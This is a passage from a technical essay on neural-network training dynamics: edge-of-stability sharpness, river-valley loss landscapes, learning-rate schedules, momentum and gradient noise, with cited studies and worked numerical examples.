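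At first the distance is small, and the curvature rises by about 0.05 per step. Because the curvature is now above 20, each jump is longer than the one before. Once the distance exceeds 1, the curvature starts to fall, and it soon drops below 20. The jumps then shrink, and once the distance is below 1 again, the curvature rises. It returns to 20 after about 90 steps, and the cycle repeats.

In a network, the sharpness S takes the place of s. If the parameters are a distance x from a reference point along the direction u of greatest curvature, the gradient there is

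∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S + smaller terms,

where ∇L and ∇S are the gradients of the loss and of the sharpness at the reference point. The term xSu changes sign with x and drives the jumps. The term ½x²∇S comes from the cubic part of the loss and doesn't change sign. It points towards greater sharpness, so a step against it lowers the sharpness.

The sharpness falls once x exceeds √(2a/b), where a = −∇L·∇S measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness and b is the squared length of ∇S. In the valley above, a is ½ and b is 1, so the threshold is a distance of 1.

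Meanwhile, training keeps making progress in the other directions. Damian and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, gradient descent stays close to the path of a method that minimises the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. This fits the experiment in which the learning rate fell from 2/200 to 2/300, since that change raises the limit from 200 to 300. Their analysis assumes that progressive sharpening occurs and that only one direction reaches the limit, but in real networks several of the largest curvatures often reach it.

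### Predicting the average path

When several directions are at the limit, their jumps affect one another and often become chaotic. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) therefore predict only the path averaged over the jumps, which they call the central flow.

With one direction at the limit, x averages to zero, so the term xSu disappears. The average of x² is the variance of the jumps, σ². What remains is

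rate of change of the parameters = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S).

This is gradient flow with an added push away from sharp regions. The sharpness stays exactly at 2/η only when σ² = 2a/b, so nothing needs to be fitted to the training run. When more than one direction reaches the limit, a matrix replaces σ².

In a transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01, the predicted variance closely matched the measured variance. The central flow stayed close to the actual parameters, while gradient flow kept drifting further away. The method also predicted the smoothed loss curves of gradient descent and RMSProp (Adam without momentum) on several kinds of network. Because the derivation is informal, the support for the method comes from these matches. The method covers only full-batch training.

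The central flow splits the loss curve into the loss on the averaged path, which falls steadily, and a fluctuating amount added by the jumps between the valley walls. With one direction at the limit, the curvature is 2/η, so the jumps add about σ²/η on average. The measured loss can therefore rise while the loss on the averaged path is still falling.

### Adam, Muon and language models

With Adam, the curvature that matters is that of the Hessian, rescaled the same way Adam rescales its steps. Cohen (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, reports that in full-batch training the largest rescaled curvature typically settles at 38/η when Adam's momentum setting is 0.9. This is ten times the heavy-ball limit of 3.8/η because Adam averages recent gradients instead of adding them up, which makes its steps ten times smaller.

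Measuring sharpness in a large language model takes a lot of compute, because the usual methods need many products of the Hessian with a vector. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) use a quantity that takes less compute, called critical sharpness. It is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next training step would raise the loss. To find that rate, they double or halve a first guess until they have a range that contains it, then narrow the range by repeated halving. This usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

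For gradient descent on a quadratic surface, critical sharpness is an average of all the curvatures, each weighted by the squared component of the gradient along its direction, so it can be well below the sharpness. In language models that Kalra and colleagues trained with Adam and weight decay, critical sharpness followed the rescaled sharpness closely enough to show the same stages. Both fell during warmup as the learning rate rose, stayed roughly level while the rate was constant, and rose again when it decayed. Public checkpoints of the OLMo-2 language models, with up to 7 billion parameters, also showed progressive sharpening.

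The rise in curvature is more informative than its levelling off. Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026) point out in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* that when the loss falls at first and then oscillates, the curvature along the steps has, almost by definition, risen to 2/η. The largest curvature in any direction could still be much higher, so it is more surprising that it also stays near 2/η.

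Cai and colleagues tested more directly whether their language-model checkpoints were at the edge of stability. They ran the optimiser on their adjusted quadratic with a range of learning rates to find the lowest rate at which it diverged. If this critical rate was close to the actual training rate, they counted the checkpoint as at the edge. In one example, the optimiser was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the training rate but diverged at 1.2 times.

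Many, but not all, checkpoints were at the edge. After a large cut in the learning rate, training left the edge and didn't return during the rest of the run. After some smaller cuts, the critical rate fell back towards the training rate and training returned to the edge, as in the full-batch experiments. With a very high peak learning rate of 0.04, training went beyond the edge. The critical rate averaged only about a tenth of the training rate, and the final loss was worse.

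Muon, an optimiser that is increasingly common in language-model training, keeps the directions in each weight matrix's gradient but gives them all equal strength. Islamov and colleagues extended the idea of sharpness to such methods by using a measure of step length suited to each optimiser. In small networks with full-batch training, this generalised sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there or slightly above. With a method that moves every parameter by the same amount, the ordinary sharpness remained well below 2/η, so tracking it alone would have missed this pattern.

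On a parabola at the limit, the loss stays the same from step to step, each step exactly reverses the last, and the steps stay the same size. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that these do not all happen together in language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters. The generalised sharpness still levelled off, and the loss hovered between rising and falling. But successive steps were far from exact reversals, partly because noise from small batches makes their directions nearly perpendicular. Larger batches brought them closer to reversal. The experiments used Muon without momentum, which people normally include, so the details may differ in practice.

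### Is there an edge with small batches?

Cohen and colleagues noted in 2021 that, with small batches, the sharpness often does not settle at a value that can be predicted from the learning rate alone. One reason is that differences between batches can make training unstable even when the average curvature would not.

Suppose half the training examples give a parabola with curvature 30 and the other half a flat line, and all share the minimum x = 0. The average curvature is 15. Full-batch gradient descent with η = 0.1 multiplies x by −0.5 and converges. With one random example per step, the factor is either −2 or 1, and x² grows 2.5-fold per step on average. With B random examples per step, the average factor for x² is

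(1 − 15η)² + 225η²/B.

At η = 0.1, this is below 1 only if B is greater than 3. The first part is the usual effect of curvature and step size, and the second comes from noise. A lower learning rate or a larger batch reduces the noise part.

Cai and colleagues found that the edge of stability disappears when batches are small. Training was at the edge for less of the run with 256 sequences per batch than with 512 or 1,024. Below a threshold batch size, which differed between datasets, none of the learning rates they tried made the quadratic diverge after the early part of training. The threshold tended to be higher on datasets where larger batches could still reach nearly the best final loss.

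Meterez and colleagues disagree. They changed the batch size as well as the learning rate, multiplying each by factors from ¼ to 4, except that a batch of 1 could only be increased. With batches of 1 and 64 sequences, stability depended mainly on the ratio of the learning rate to the batch size, which suggests that noise sets the limit. With 1,024 sequences, it depended only on the learning rate. At half the training learning rate, all their checkpoints were stable, so they conclude that training stays within about a factor of two of the limit at every batch size.

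| | Cai and colleagues | Meterez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the test changes | Learning rate | Learning rate and batch size |
| Length of the test | A fixed number of steps | Up to a tenth of the training tokens |
| Treatment of negative curvature | Cancelled with a penalty on distance | Left out of the quadratic |
| Model sizes | 43 million to 787 million | 150 million |
| Finding for small batches | No edge below a threshold | An edge that noise produces |

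A test that changes only the learning rate can detect instability caused by noise, but can't distinguish it from instability caused by curvature. A short test can also miss a disturbance that grows slowly. Meterez and colleagues object that the tests in one version of Cai and colleagues' work, which used models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, lasted at most 50 steps. A disturbance that grows by 0.1% per step grows by only 5% in 50 steps, but about 22,000-fold in 10,000 steps. The penalty in Cai and colleagues' test could also hide slow growth, because it pulls the parameters back towards the checkpoint at every step.

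The longer test also has weaknesses. It holds Adam's rescaling fixed, which made nearly every setting diverge until Meterez and colleagues removed the 1% of text sequences with the most extreme curvature. Its learning rates are a factor of two apart, so it locates the limit only roughly. Cai and colleagues, by contrast, define their threshold as the batch size at which the critical learning rate averages 1.1 times the training rate. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how close to the limit training must be to count as being at the edge.

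The two sets of results are consistent if small-batch training is near a limit set by noise, where instability builds up slowly. A larger batch would then make a small-batch run more stable but would have little effect on a run that already uses very large batches.

### Early loss spikes and warmup

The sharpness can be above 2/η from the first step. In the two-parameter model, with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², suppose training starts at (5, 0.22) with η = 0.1. This point is close to a minimum with a sharpness of about 25, which is above the limit of 20. The loss starts at 0.005, climbs to about 8.4 at step 11, and falls below 0.001 by step 16. The large steps move the parameters to a flatter minimum, with a sharpness of about 12.8, where training is stable at this learning rate.

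Researchers call this a catapult, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that the edge of stability amounts to a never-ending series of very small catapults. The same learning rate can also make the loss grow without limit, as it does when starting from (10, 0.11), where the sharpness is about 100.

Warmup reduces this danger by starting with a low learning rate, so the limit starts high and falls gradually as the rate rises. The sharpness can then fall in small corrections instead of one large jump, which fits the decline that Kalra and colleagues measured during warmup. On this account, warmup should matter most when the initial sharpness is far above the limit for the planned peak rate.

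Rare tokens can also cause spikes, according to Meterez and colleagues. When a token has been absent for many batches, Adam's record of the typical gradient size for that token's parameters shrinks towards zero. When the token returns, Adam divides by this tiny number and can take a very large step. The effect was extreme in their test because they kept the record fixed. Ordinary Adam adds the new gradient to the record before dividing, which limits the size of the step. A spike that follows unusual text may therefore be weak evidence of whether the learning rate suits the rest of the network.

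### What to conclude when the loss goes up

If training followed the rolling-ball picture, any rise in the full-batch loss would mean the learning rate was too high. Cohen and colleagues tested this in 2021 with a rule that resets the learning rate at every step to 1 divided by the current sharpness, which keeps the loss falling. A learning rate fixed at 1 divided by the initial sharpness often raised the loss but trained the network much faster.

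Chen and colleagues also found that, in language models with 22 million and 130 million parameters, raising the learning rate from a checkpoint could increase the loss at first but still give a lower validation loss at the end of the schedule.

A brief rise in the loss followed by a recovery is therefore normal and isn't a good reason to lower the learning rate. A loss that keeps rising, or that ends higher than in a run with a lower peak rate, is much stronger evidence that the rate is too high.

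A drop in loss right after lowering the learning rate is weak evidence that the higher rate was slowing training. Smaller steps shrink the jumps between the valley walls, so the loss can drop quickly even if the higher rate was making faster progress along the averaged path. To compare two rates fairly, one can start two runs from the same checkpoint, train each at its own rate for a while, and decay both rates to the same low value before comparing the losses.

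## Steep walls and a slow valley floor

At the edge of stability, the parameters jump back and forth along the few directions of greatest curvature, but the loss still falls over long stretches of training because the parameters also move in other directions. The valley picture generalizes this: a few steep directions form the walls of the loss surface, and training makes its lasting progress along a gently sloping floor. This requires a gap between large and small curvatures, and learning must happen where the curvature is small. Researchers found good evidence for the gap early on, but their gradient measurements seemed to show that learning happened in the steep directions.

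### A few large curvatures and many small ones

The spectrum of the Hessian is the list of its eigenvalues. When a network learns to sort examples into k classes, the spectrum usually has about k large positive eigenvalues, and nearly all the others are close to zero. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, credit this observation to Sagun and colleagues and confirm it in their networks. The eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are called dominant directions, and the rest are called bulk directions. The digit-reading network, with 13,002 parameters and ten classes, would have about ten dominant directions and nearly 13,000 bulk ones.

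The smallest valley of this kind has one direction of each type:

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²).

The curvature is 1,000 along x and 1 along y, so the stability limit for x caps the learning rate at 0.002. At that rate, y shrinks by only 0.2% per step and takes about 350 steps to halve. Without x, a learning rate of 1 would take y to its minimum in one step. The steep wall along x therefore limits how fast y can move along the valley floor, even after x has reached zero.

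### Where the gradient points

Gur-Ari and colleagues measured how much of the gradient's squared length lies in the k dominant directions. They trained with SGD but computed the gradient and the Hessian over the whole training set. In networks that classified handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, this share started small and soon rose close to 1. After about 100 steps, the dominant directions, which are the top ten eigenvectors of the Hessian, continued to span much the same space, while the next ten eigenvectors soon pointed elsewhere.

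A short step of gradient descent lowers the loss by about the learning rate η times the gradient's squared length. If nearly all of that squared length lies in ten directions, a step confined to those directions should lower the loss almost as much as a full step. Gur-Ari and colleagues therefore suggested that learning may happen in "a tiny, slowly-evolving subspace", provided the steps are short enough for this estimate to hold.

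They illustrated the idea with a classifier that has no hidden layer and learns to separate two very tight clusters of points. If each point has d coordinates, the classifier has 2d parameters. Only the difference between its two scores at each cluster's centre affects the loss, so two curvatures are positive and the other 2d − 2 are zero. The gradient lies entirely in the two dominant directions, so all the learning happens there. But the bulk directions here are exactly level, whereas in a real network a bulk direction can have almost no curvature and still slope downhill, like a straight ramp.

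### Training without the dominant directions

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) tested the suggestion directly in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained small networks on 5,000 digits, 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Once about 95% of the gradient's length lay in the dominant directions, they split the run into two branches. One kept only the part of each update in the dominant directions, which they recomputed at every step, and the other kept only the rest.

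The dominant-only branch stopped reducing the training loss. The bulk-only branch reduced it as well as ordinary SGD did, although it discarded most of every update. Near-complete training doesn't explain these results, because the photograph classifier had reached a training accuracy of only about 53% at the split, and the sentence classifier about 69%.

Song and colleagues explain the result with the valley above. They split its loss into two "batches", L + 100xy and L − 100xy, whose average is L. SGD picks one at random for each step. With η = 0.0001, the updates are

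new x = 0.9x ± 0.01y,
new y = 0.9999y ± 0.01x,

with the same random sign in both lines. The batches disagree about where the bottom of the valley is, so x never settles at zero. When y is 1, x is typically about 0.023 in size. That is a small displacement, but the wall is so steep that the slope of the full loss there is about 23 across the valley and 1 along it. More than 99% of the gradient's length lies in the dominant direction.

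The large slope brings no lasting progress because noise cancels the reduction in loss. With y at 1, each step removes about 0.05 of loss on average by correcting x, and batch noise adds about 0.05 back. The same step lowers the loss along the floor by only 0.0001, but nothing reverses that reduction. If we delete the updates to y, x keeps jittering and the average loss stays at about 0.76. If we delete the updates to x instead, y shrinks as before.

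The estimate based on the gradient's length gives the right fall in loss for a single noiseless step from a point on the wall, but it goes wrong for SGD because the next noisy step puts the parameters back on the wall. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) makes this exact by deriving the learning rates at which a single step of each kind of update lowers the expected loss.

If noise causes the alignment, removing the noise should remove it. When Song and colleagues switched a run from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, the share of the gradient in the dominant directions quickly fell to almost zero, and it rose again when they switched back. At small learning rates the two methods followed nearly the same path, although their gradients pointed in very different directions. The alignment returned in full-batch training at the edge of stability, because jumps across the valley displace the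 parameters as noise does. Again, training worked with bulk-only updates but failed with dominant-only updates.

Later experiments support the division of labour but show that the steep directions still matter:

- *BSFA* (2025) scales the two parts of the update separately. Larger bulk updates speed up training, while smaller dominant updates make it smoother.
- *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) repeats the test with several copies of a network that train separately and regularly average their parameters. Bulk-only steps match or slightly beat the full ones.
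- *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) uses bulk-only updates from the very start. They often match or beat SGD's accuracy, but at larger learning rates they frequently diverge early.

The early divergence makes sense if the valley bends. Bulk-only updates never correct a displacement across the valley, so the parameters can drift up a wall as the floor turns. Song and colleagues' result therefore shows where progress comes from once a network is in the valley, but not that bulk-only updates would work throughout training.

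*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) uses "bulk" for a different subspace than Song and colleagues do, and reports that training confined to it fails. That subspace comes from the matrix that describes how the trained parameters depend on the initial ones, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### The river and the hillsides

The river-valley model of Wen and colleagues applies the same geometry to language models. On the river, the gradient points in the direction of least curvature, so the loss slopes along the river but not towards either wall. The model also requires clearly positive curvature in every other direction.

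Under these assumptions, the loss is the height of the river at the nearest point plus an extra height from bouncing on the hillsides. Wen and colleagues prove that the distance travelled downstream is nearly proportional to the sum of the learning rates used so far. The extra height is proportional to the current learning rate. Their proof for SGD also assumes that the river is straight and that all the noise points across it.

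A simple valley shows how this produces the loss curve of a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of training and then falls quickly. Let the loss be

L(x, y) = 3 + 50x² − 0.1y,

and suppose that batches add random noise with a standard deviation of 25 to the slope across the valley. After 10,000 steps from x = y = 0, two constant learning rates give these averages:

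| Learning rate | Height of the river | Extra height from bouncing | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.90 | 0.16 | 3.06 |
| 0.0001 | 2.99 | 0.02 | 3.01 |

The run with the higher rate looks worse, but it is ten times as far downstream. If its rate drops to 0.0001, the bouncing dies down and the loss falls to about 2.92 within 200 steps. The other run would need about 90,000 more steps to bring its river height down to 2.90. A nearly flat loss curve while the rate is constant can therefore hide steady progress until the rate falls.

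### How quickly to lower the rate

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, work out the extra height for a simple valley. If a wall has curvature a and the noise has standard deviation σ, the squared displacement settles at about ησ²/(2a) when η is well below the stability limit. Multiplying by a/2 gives the extra loss,

ησ²/4.

A steeper wall holds the parameters closer to the valley floor, but a given displacement raises the loss more. These two effects cancel, so every steep direction with the same noise adds the same amount to the loss, whatever its curvature. Lowering η reduces all these contributions in proportion.

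They tested this on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, ending otherwise similar runs at different learning rates. For all but the smallest final rates, the validation loss was close to 3.145 + 110 × (final learning rate). Lowering the final rate from 0.0006 to 0.0001 would reduce the loss by about 0.055. The loss was lowest at a final rate of about 0.00005 and rose again below that, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the rate falling too quickly for the bouncing to die down.

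The learning rate has two effects during the decay. It determines how much new noise enters, which favours a low rate, and how quickly old displacements shrink, which favours a high one. If we choose the rate at each step to leave the smallest possible displacement, the best schedule for a wall of curvature a is approximately

η_t = (η/2) / (1 + aηt/2),

where η is the constant rate and t counts steps from the start of the decay. The rate halves at once and then falls roughly as 1/t. Wen and colleagues derive the same form. A less steep wall needs a longer decay, because the parameters return to the floor more slowly.

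The model also affects what to do after the decay. People who want to continue training usually go back to the checkpoint from before the decay. Wen and colleagues reasoned that the decay phase also moves the parameters downstream, so going back wastes that progress. They instead continued from the decayed checkpoint and raised the learning rate again. In models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, a single run of this kind gave losses within 0.006 of those from separate cosine-schedule runs for 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens. It made little difference whether the decay took 8% or 12% of training, but starting a decay just after a loss spike raised the final loss by about 0.02 in one test.

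### Evidence from lines between checkpoints

To look for the valley in a real model, Wen and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 at a constant learning rate and measured the loss along the straight line between its checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens. The loss fell and then rose, like the cross-section of a valley. They also started a second run from the 20-billion-token checkpoint and lowered the learning rate over the next 5 billion tokens. The loss fell steadily along the straight line from that checkpoint to the end of the second run.

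The model predicts both shapes. During the constant phase, the two checkpoints sit at unrelated positions on the hillsides, so their displacements partly cancel at the midpoint. If the displacements are independent, the extra height there is half that at the ends. During the decay, the parameters move from the hillside down to the river, so the line between the checkpoints runs downhill.

However, an ordinary bowl with noisy steps would give the same two shapes, because the parameters would hover around the minimum while the learning rate was constant and move towards it during the decay. The lines are good evidence that the parameters bounce around lower ground, but not that this ground is a long, narrow river.

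The strict definition also fits real networks poorly. It allows only one direction without clearly positive curvature, whereas networks with spare parameters have many directions with almost no curvature. From the slope of 110 in their formula, Liu and colleagues estimate that GPT-2 has about 5 million steep directions, or 4% of its parameters, which would leave more than 100 million gentle ones. The estimate depends on their simplified version of Adam, but even if it were far off, there would still be far more than one gentle direction. Wen and colleagues propose a river with many dimensions, which is closer to a broad valley floor, but their main proofs don't cover it.

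### Why language might have steep walls

Wen and colleagues suggest that the walls come from words that are hard to predict. Their example is a table that predicts a resident's name from the name of a city. In some cities almost everyone has the same name, while in others the names vary widely. If p₁, p₂, … are the true probabilities of the names in one city, the curvatures of that city's loss at the best prediction add up to

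1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …).

The sum is about 0.02 for two names at 99% and 1%, and 0.5 for two equally common names, which is about 25 times as large. The unpredictable cities therefore form the steep walls, while the predictable ones form the gentle floor, where the model can keep becoming more confident for a long time.

They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences about cities and residents, once with a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one. The decay helped more in cities with more varied names, with a rank correlation of 0.388. For the most predictable cities, the constant rate did slightly better on average. These results fit the explanation, but a correlation of that size leaves much of the variation unexplained. The table also gives each city its own parameters, whereas in a language model the same parameters help predict many different words.

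*Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (Belloni, Noci and Orvieto, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that ambiguous words are the whole explanation. It compares a language model of 160 million parameters with a small convolutional network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. In both, the loss fell slowly while the learning rate was constant, then dropped suddenly as the rate decreased. The loss also formed a valley between checkpoints from the constant phase and a steady descent across the decay. The classifier needed a longer decay to match a cosine schedule, about 35% of training compared with 20%. Because the classifier doesn't predict words, the valley must have a more general cause, although other kinds of ambiguous examples might contribute.

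### Momentum as a way to take larger steps

In the usual story, momentum helps because it builds up speed along the valley. Lu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape*, argue that it helps mainly by letting training tolerate a larger learning rate. They write momentum as a running average,

new m = βm + (1 − β) × gradient,

and move the parameters by −η times the new m. For a gentle river that turns slowly, they prove that momentum raises the highest stable learning rate by a factor of about (1 + β)/(1 − β). At a given learning rate, it hardly changes the speed downstream.

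On the valley 500x² − y, for example, plain gradient descent needs a learning rate η below 0.002. The floor has a slope of 1, so each step moves y by η. Averaging past slopes with β = 0.9 raises the limit on η 19-fold, to 0.038. The larger rate is safe because successive slopes across the valley have opposite signs and largely cancel in the average. Along the floor, the slopes are identical, so once the average has built up, it is still 1 and each step still moves y by η. Averaging therefore speeds up movement along the floor only if we raise η.

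Lu and colleagues tested this on a language model with about 20 million parameters that learned from short children's stories. With SGD at a learning rate of 1, training diverged without momentum but reached a low loss with β = 0.9 or 0.95. At a rate of 0.1, changing β from 0.9 to 0.95 made little difference. With Adam, loss curves were similar at a low rate whatever the momentum, but at higher rates momentum made training more stable. The highest stable rate grew with β in both optimisers, though with Adam it fell again as β approached 1. Under the theory, a β near 1 should cause trouble if the river bends, because the long average still contains slopes from before the bend.

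Defazio (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *ScheduleFree+* while working on larger batches. At low learning rates, language models reached the same loss with and without momentum, but at higher rates, training without momentum got worse and then diverged. Larger batches work best with higher learning rates, which would explain why momentum matters more for them.

Song and colleagues' measurements seem to disagree at first. For each set of directions, they calculated an effective learning rate, which is the rate at which plain gradient descent would make the same progress against the gradient. These are averages over the first 1,000 steps of full-batch training on film-review sentences:

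| Optimiser | Learning rate setting | Effective rate, dominant directions | Effective rate, bulk directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| With momentum | 0.01 | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.001 | 0.0325 | 0.4672 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 2.6639 |

Momentum made gradient descent about eight times faster in the bulk directions at the same setting. But heavy-ball momentum with β = 0.9 effectively multiplies the learning rate by ten, so the run with momentum had a larger learning rate in Lu and colleagues' units.

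This doesn't explain the Adam rows, where momentum raised the bulk rate nearly sixfold even though Adam averages its gradients. One possible reason is that momentum damps the jumps between the walls, which would make Adam's rescaling lengthen the steps along the floor. Lu and colleagues' theorem covers only plain momentum, so it leaves out this effect.

### The same curves without a valley

Cutting the learning rate can make the loss drop suddenly even when the surface has no valley walls or floor and the steps have no noise. One example is gradient descent on the single-parameter loss |x|, whose slope is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x, however close x is to zero. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and a start at x = 10.05, the loss falls for 100 steps and then stays at 0.05, because x alternates between 0.05 and −0.05. If we then cut η to 0.01, x reaches zero in five steps.

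The function |x| is convex but not smooth, since its slope changes abruptly at zero. Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, used theory for such functions to predict loss curves in language-model training. The theory gives an upper bound on how far the loss at the last step can be above the lowest loss. The bound depends only on the learning rates, the distance D from the start to the solution, and the typical length G of the gradients. For T steps at the best constant rate, it is

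(DG/√T) × √(1 + 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/(T − 1)).

The sum under the root grows like the logarithm of T. Lowering the rate at the end removes this growth. For 10,000 steps, with the best peak rate for each schedule, the general bound gives:

| Schedule | Bound, as a multiple of DG/√T |
|---|---|
| Constant throughout | 3.3 |
| Constant, then a linear decay over the last fifth | 2.2 |
| Linear decay throughout | 2.0 |

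When Schaipp and colleagues plotted the bound step by step, it closely resembled the validation loss of a language model with 210 million parameters, including the sudden drop during the decay. The bound also correctly implied that the best peak rate for a cosine schedule is about twice that for warmup-stable-decay. They then used it to choose learning rates for extending the training of models with 124 and 210 million parameters, which gave noticeably lower losses than continuing at the old rate. They suggest that the bound may be a much simpler explanation than the river valley.

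The theory assumes a convex loss, which is clearly false of the surface as a whole. Along Frankle's straight lines from early checkpoints to trained networks, the loss rose before it fell, which can't happen on a convex surface. The theory also describes SGD, while the language models used Adam. The theory might still work if the loss behaves like a convex function along the path training takes.

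Belloni and colleagues tested a condition weaker than convexity. At points along the run, they checked whether the downhill direction leaned even slightly towards the parameters where that run ended. It did in nearly all cases, for both the language model and the photograph classifier. Tran and colleagues had found the opposite for GPT-2, but they measured the lean towards the end point of a different run.

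### Which observations could separate the accounts

The two accounts overlap because a valley can be convex, as in the example 3 + 50x² − 0.1y. Defazio suggests that the river may be a long convex valley whose walls vary in steepness, not a winding gorge. It is still disputed whether the split between walls and floor adds anything to the convex bound. The shape of the loss curve can't settle this because both accounts reproduce it, and the lines between checkpoints can't either because any convex surface with noisy steps would allow them.

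Methods that avoid the decay don't settle the question either. Schedule-free training keeps a high learning rate but returns a running average of the parameters. In *Through the River*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2025) applied a short decay at a very low learning rate to checkpoints of a model with 124 million parameters. The rate was too low for much progress along the valley floor, so any drop in loss should measure how far up the walls the checkpoint had been. The loss of ordinary Adam checkpoints fell sharply, while that of well-tuned schedule-free checkpoints hardly changed. On the valley account, averaging had already cancelled the bouncing between the walls. But convex theory also gives good guarantees for averaged parameters, so it leads us to expect the same result.

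Comparisons of learning-rate schedules provide some evidence for the convex account. The bound in that account is lowest when the rate decays linearly from the start, whereas the river-valley model implies that the rate should stay high for as long as possible. In Defazio's experiments, linear decay consistently beat warmup-stable-decay when both were tuned for the same length of run. This is evidence against a valley with a clean gap between steep walls and a gentle floor, but not against one with many directions of intermediate steepness, which would need a longer decay to settle.

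The dominant and bulk experiments favour the valley account over the convex bound. The bound contains only the overall length of the gradient, so it gives no reason to expect training to work just as well with most of each update removed. However, the clearest of these experiments used small classifiers, and nobody in these studies repeated them across the constant and decay phases of a language model. The valley account predicts that, in such a test, bulk-only updates during the constant phase should preserve the progress that a later decay reveals. During the decay, dominant-only updates should produce most of the sudden drop in loss, and bulk-only updates should produce little of it.

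Another test is to measure the loss along a straight line between distant checkpoints. On a convex surface, the loss at the midpoint can never exceed the average of the losses at the two ends. A winding river could push the midpoint loss above that average, because the line would cut across a hillside. Wen and colleagues found no such rise between checkpoints 5 billion tokens apart. Testing checkpoints much further apart, each taken after its own short decay to remove the bouncing, would show whether the valley floor bends enough for the convex account to fail.

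## Does gradient noise shake training out of bad places?

In the valley picture, batch noise only keeps the parameters up on the walls until the learning rate falls. In the shaken-surface picture, noise has a more useful role and acts like heat. Random batches jolt the parameters out of narrow pits, and the parameters end up in wide ones, which are harder to leave. Smaller batches and higher learning rates raise the temperature.

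For this to work, the loss surface must have pits to escape. The noise must be random and about equally strong everywhere and in every direction. Training must also last long enough for the parameters to reach an equilibrium, in which the time they spend in each region depends only on the surface and the temperature, not on where they started.

### The temperature of a training run

If the slope on a single example differs from the average slope by a random amount with variance σ², averaging over a batch of B examples cuts this variance to σ²/B. With learning rate η, each step adds a random displacement with variance η²σ²/B to the ordinary downhill move.

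The simplest diffusion model turns the steps into continuous motion by letting each one take a time η. One unit of time contains 1/η steps, so the noise adds a variance of ησ²/B per unit of time. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, give the version for many parameters:

dX = −∇L(X) dt + √(η/B) Σ(X)^(1/2) dW,

where X is the list of parameters, Σ is the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients, and W is Brownian motion, the path of a particle under random forces. The learning rate and the batch size appear only as the ratio η/B. The model therefore predicts that doubling both gives the same loss after the same amount of data. Practitioners call this the linear scaling rule.

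If σ² is the same everywhere, the equilibrium follows from a balance. The slope drives the parameters downhill, while noise spreads them from crowded places to empty ones. These flows cancel when the probability density at w is proportional to

exp(−L(w)/T), with T = ησ²/(2B).

T acts as the temperature. On a ridge 10T above the bottom of a pit, the density is about 1/22,000 of that at the bottom. Halving the batch size doubles T, so the same ridge is 5 times the new T above the bottom, and the density there rises to about 1/150 of that at the bottom. If two pits in one dimension are equally deep but have curvatures of 1 and 100, the parameters would spend ten times as long in the wider one, which has curvature 1.

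### Noise is strongest in steep directions

Real gradient noise isn't uniform. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD*, derive its covariance from the way batches are drawn:

C(w) = (1/B) × [average of gᵢgᵢᵀ − ggᵀ],

where gᵢ is the gradient on example i and g is the average gradient. Both depend on w. With squared error, gᵢ is the network's error on example i times the gradient of its output. If the network fits every example exactly, all the gᵢ are zero and the noise vanishes, whatever the batch size.

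The same formula explains why the noise is larger in directions where the loss curves more sharply. Near a minimum where the errors on different examples are similar in size, C is roughly the squared error divided by B, times the average of ∇f∇fᵀ. That average is also the part of the Hessian that produces positive curvature.

The diffusion model predicts that the displacement in a direction with curvature λ settles at a variance of ησ²/(2Bλ). If the noise is the same in every direction, steeper directions should show less spread. If σ² is instead proportional to λ, the curvature cancels and every steep direction should show the same spread.

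In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 6.6 million parameters in 50 independent SGD runs, all started from the same point. They measured how far the runs spread along the 20 steepest directions. The spread levelled off at a value that was proportional to the learning rate and nearly the same regardless of curvature. This result is inconsistent with describing the noise by a single temperature for all directions.

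Gradient noise also changes with distance from the starting point. In *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) moved the parameters of untrained language models a distance r in random directions and measured the variance of the gradient. The variance fitted a constant plus a term that grew as r^0.98 in a model with 100 million parameters and as r^1.49 in one with a billion. Training does not move parameters in random directions, so the variance may grow differently during real training.

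### Gentle directions never settle

Training takes about 1/(2ηλ) steps to reach equilibrium in a direction with curvature λ, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, that is 5 steps for a curvature of 10, but 500,000 steps for a curvature of 0.0001. Most directions in a large network have almost no curvature, so a typical run ends long before it reaches equilibrium in them.

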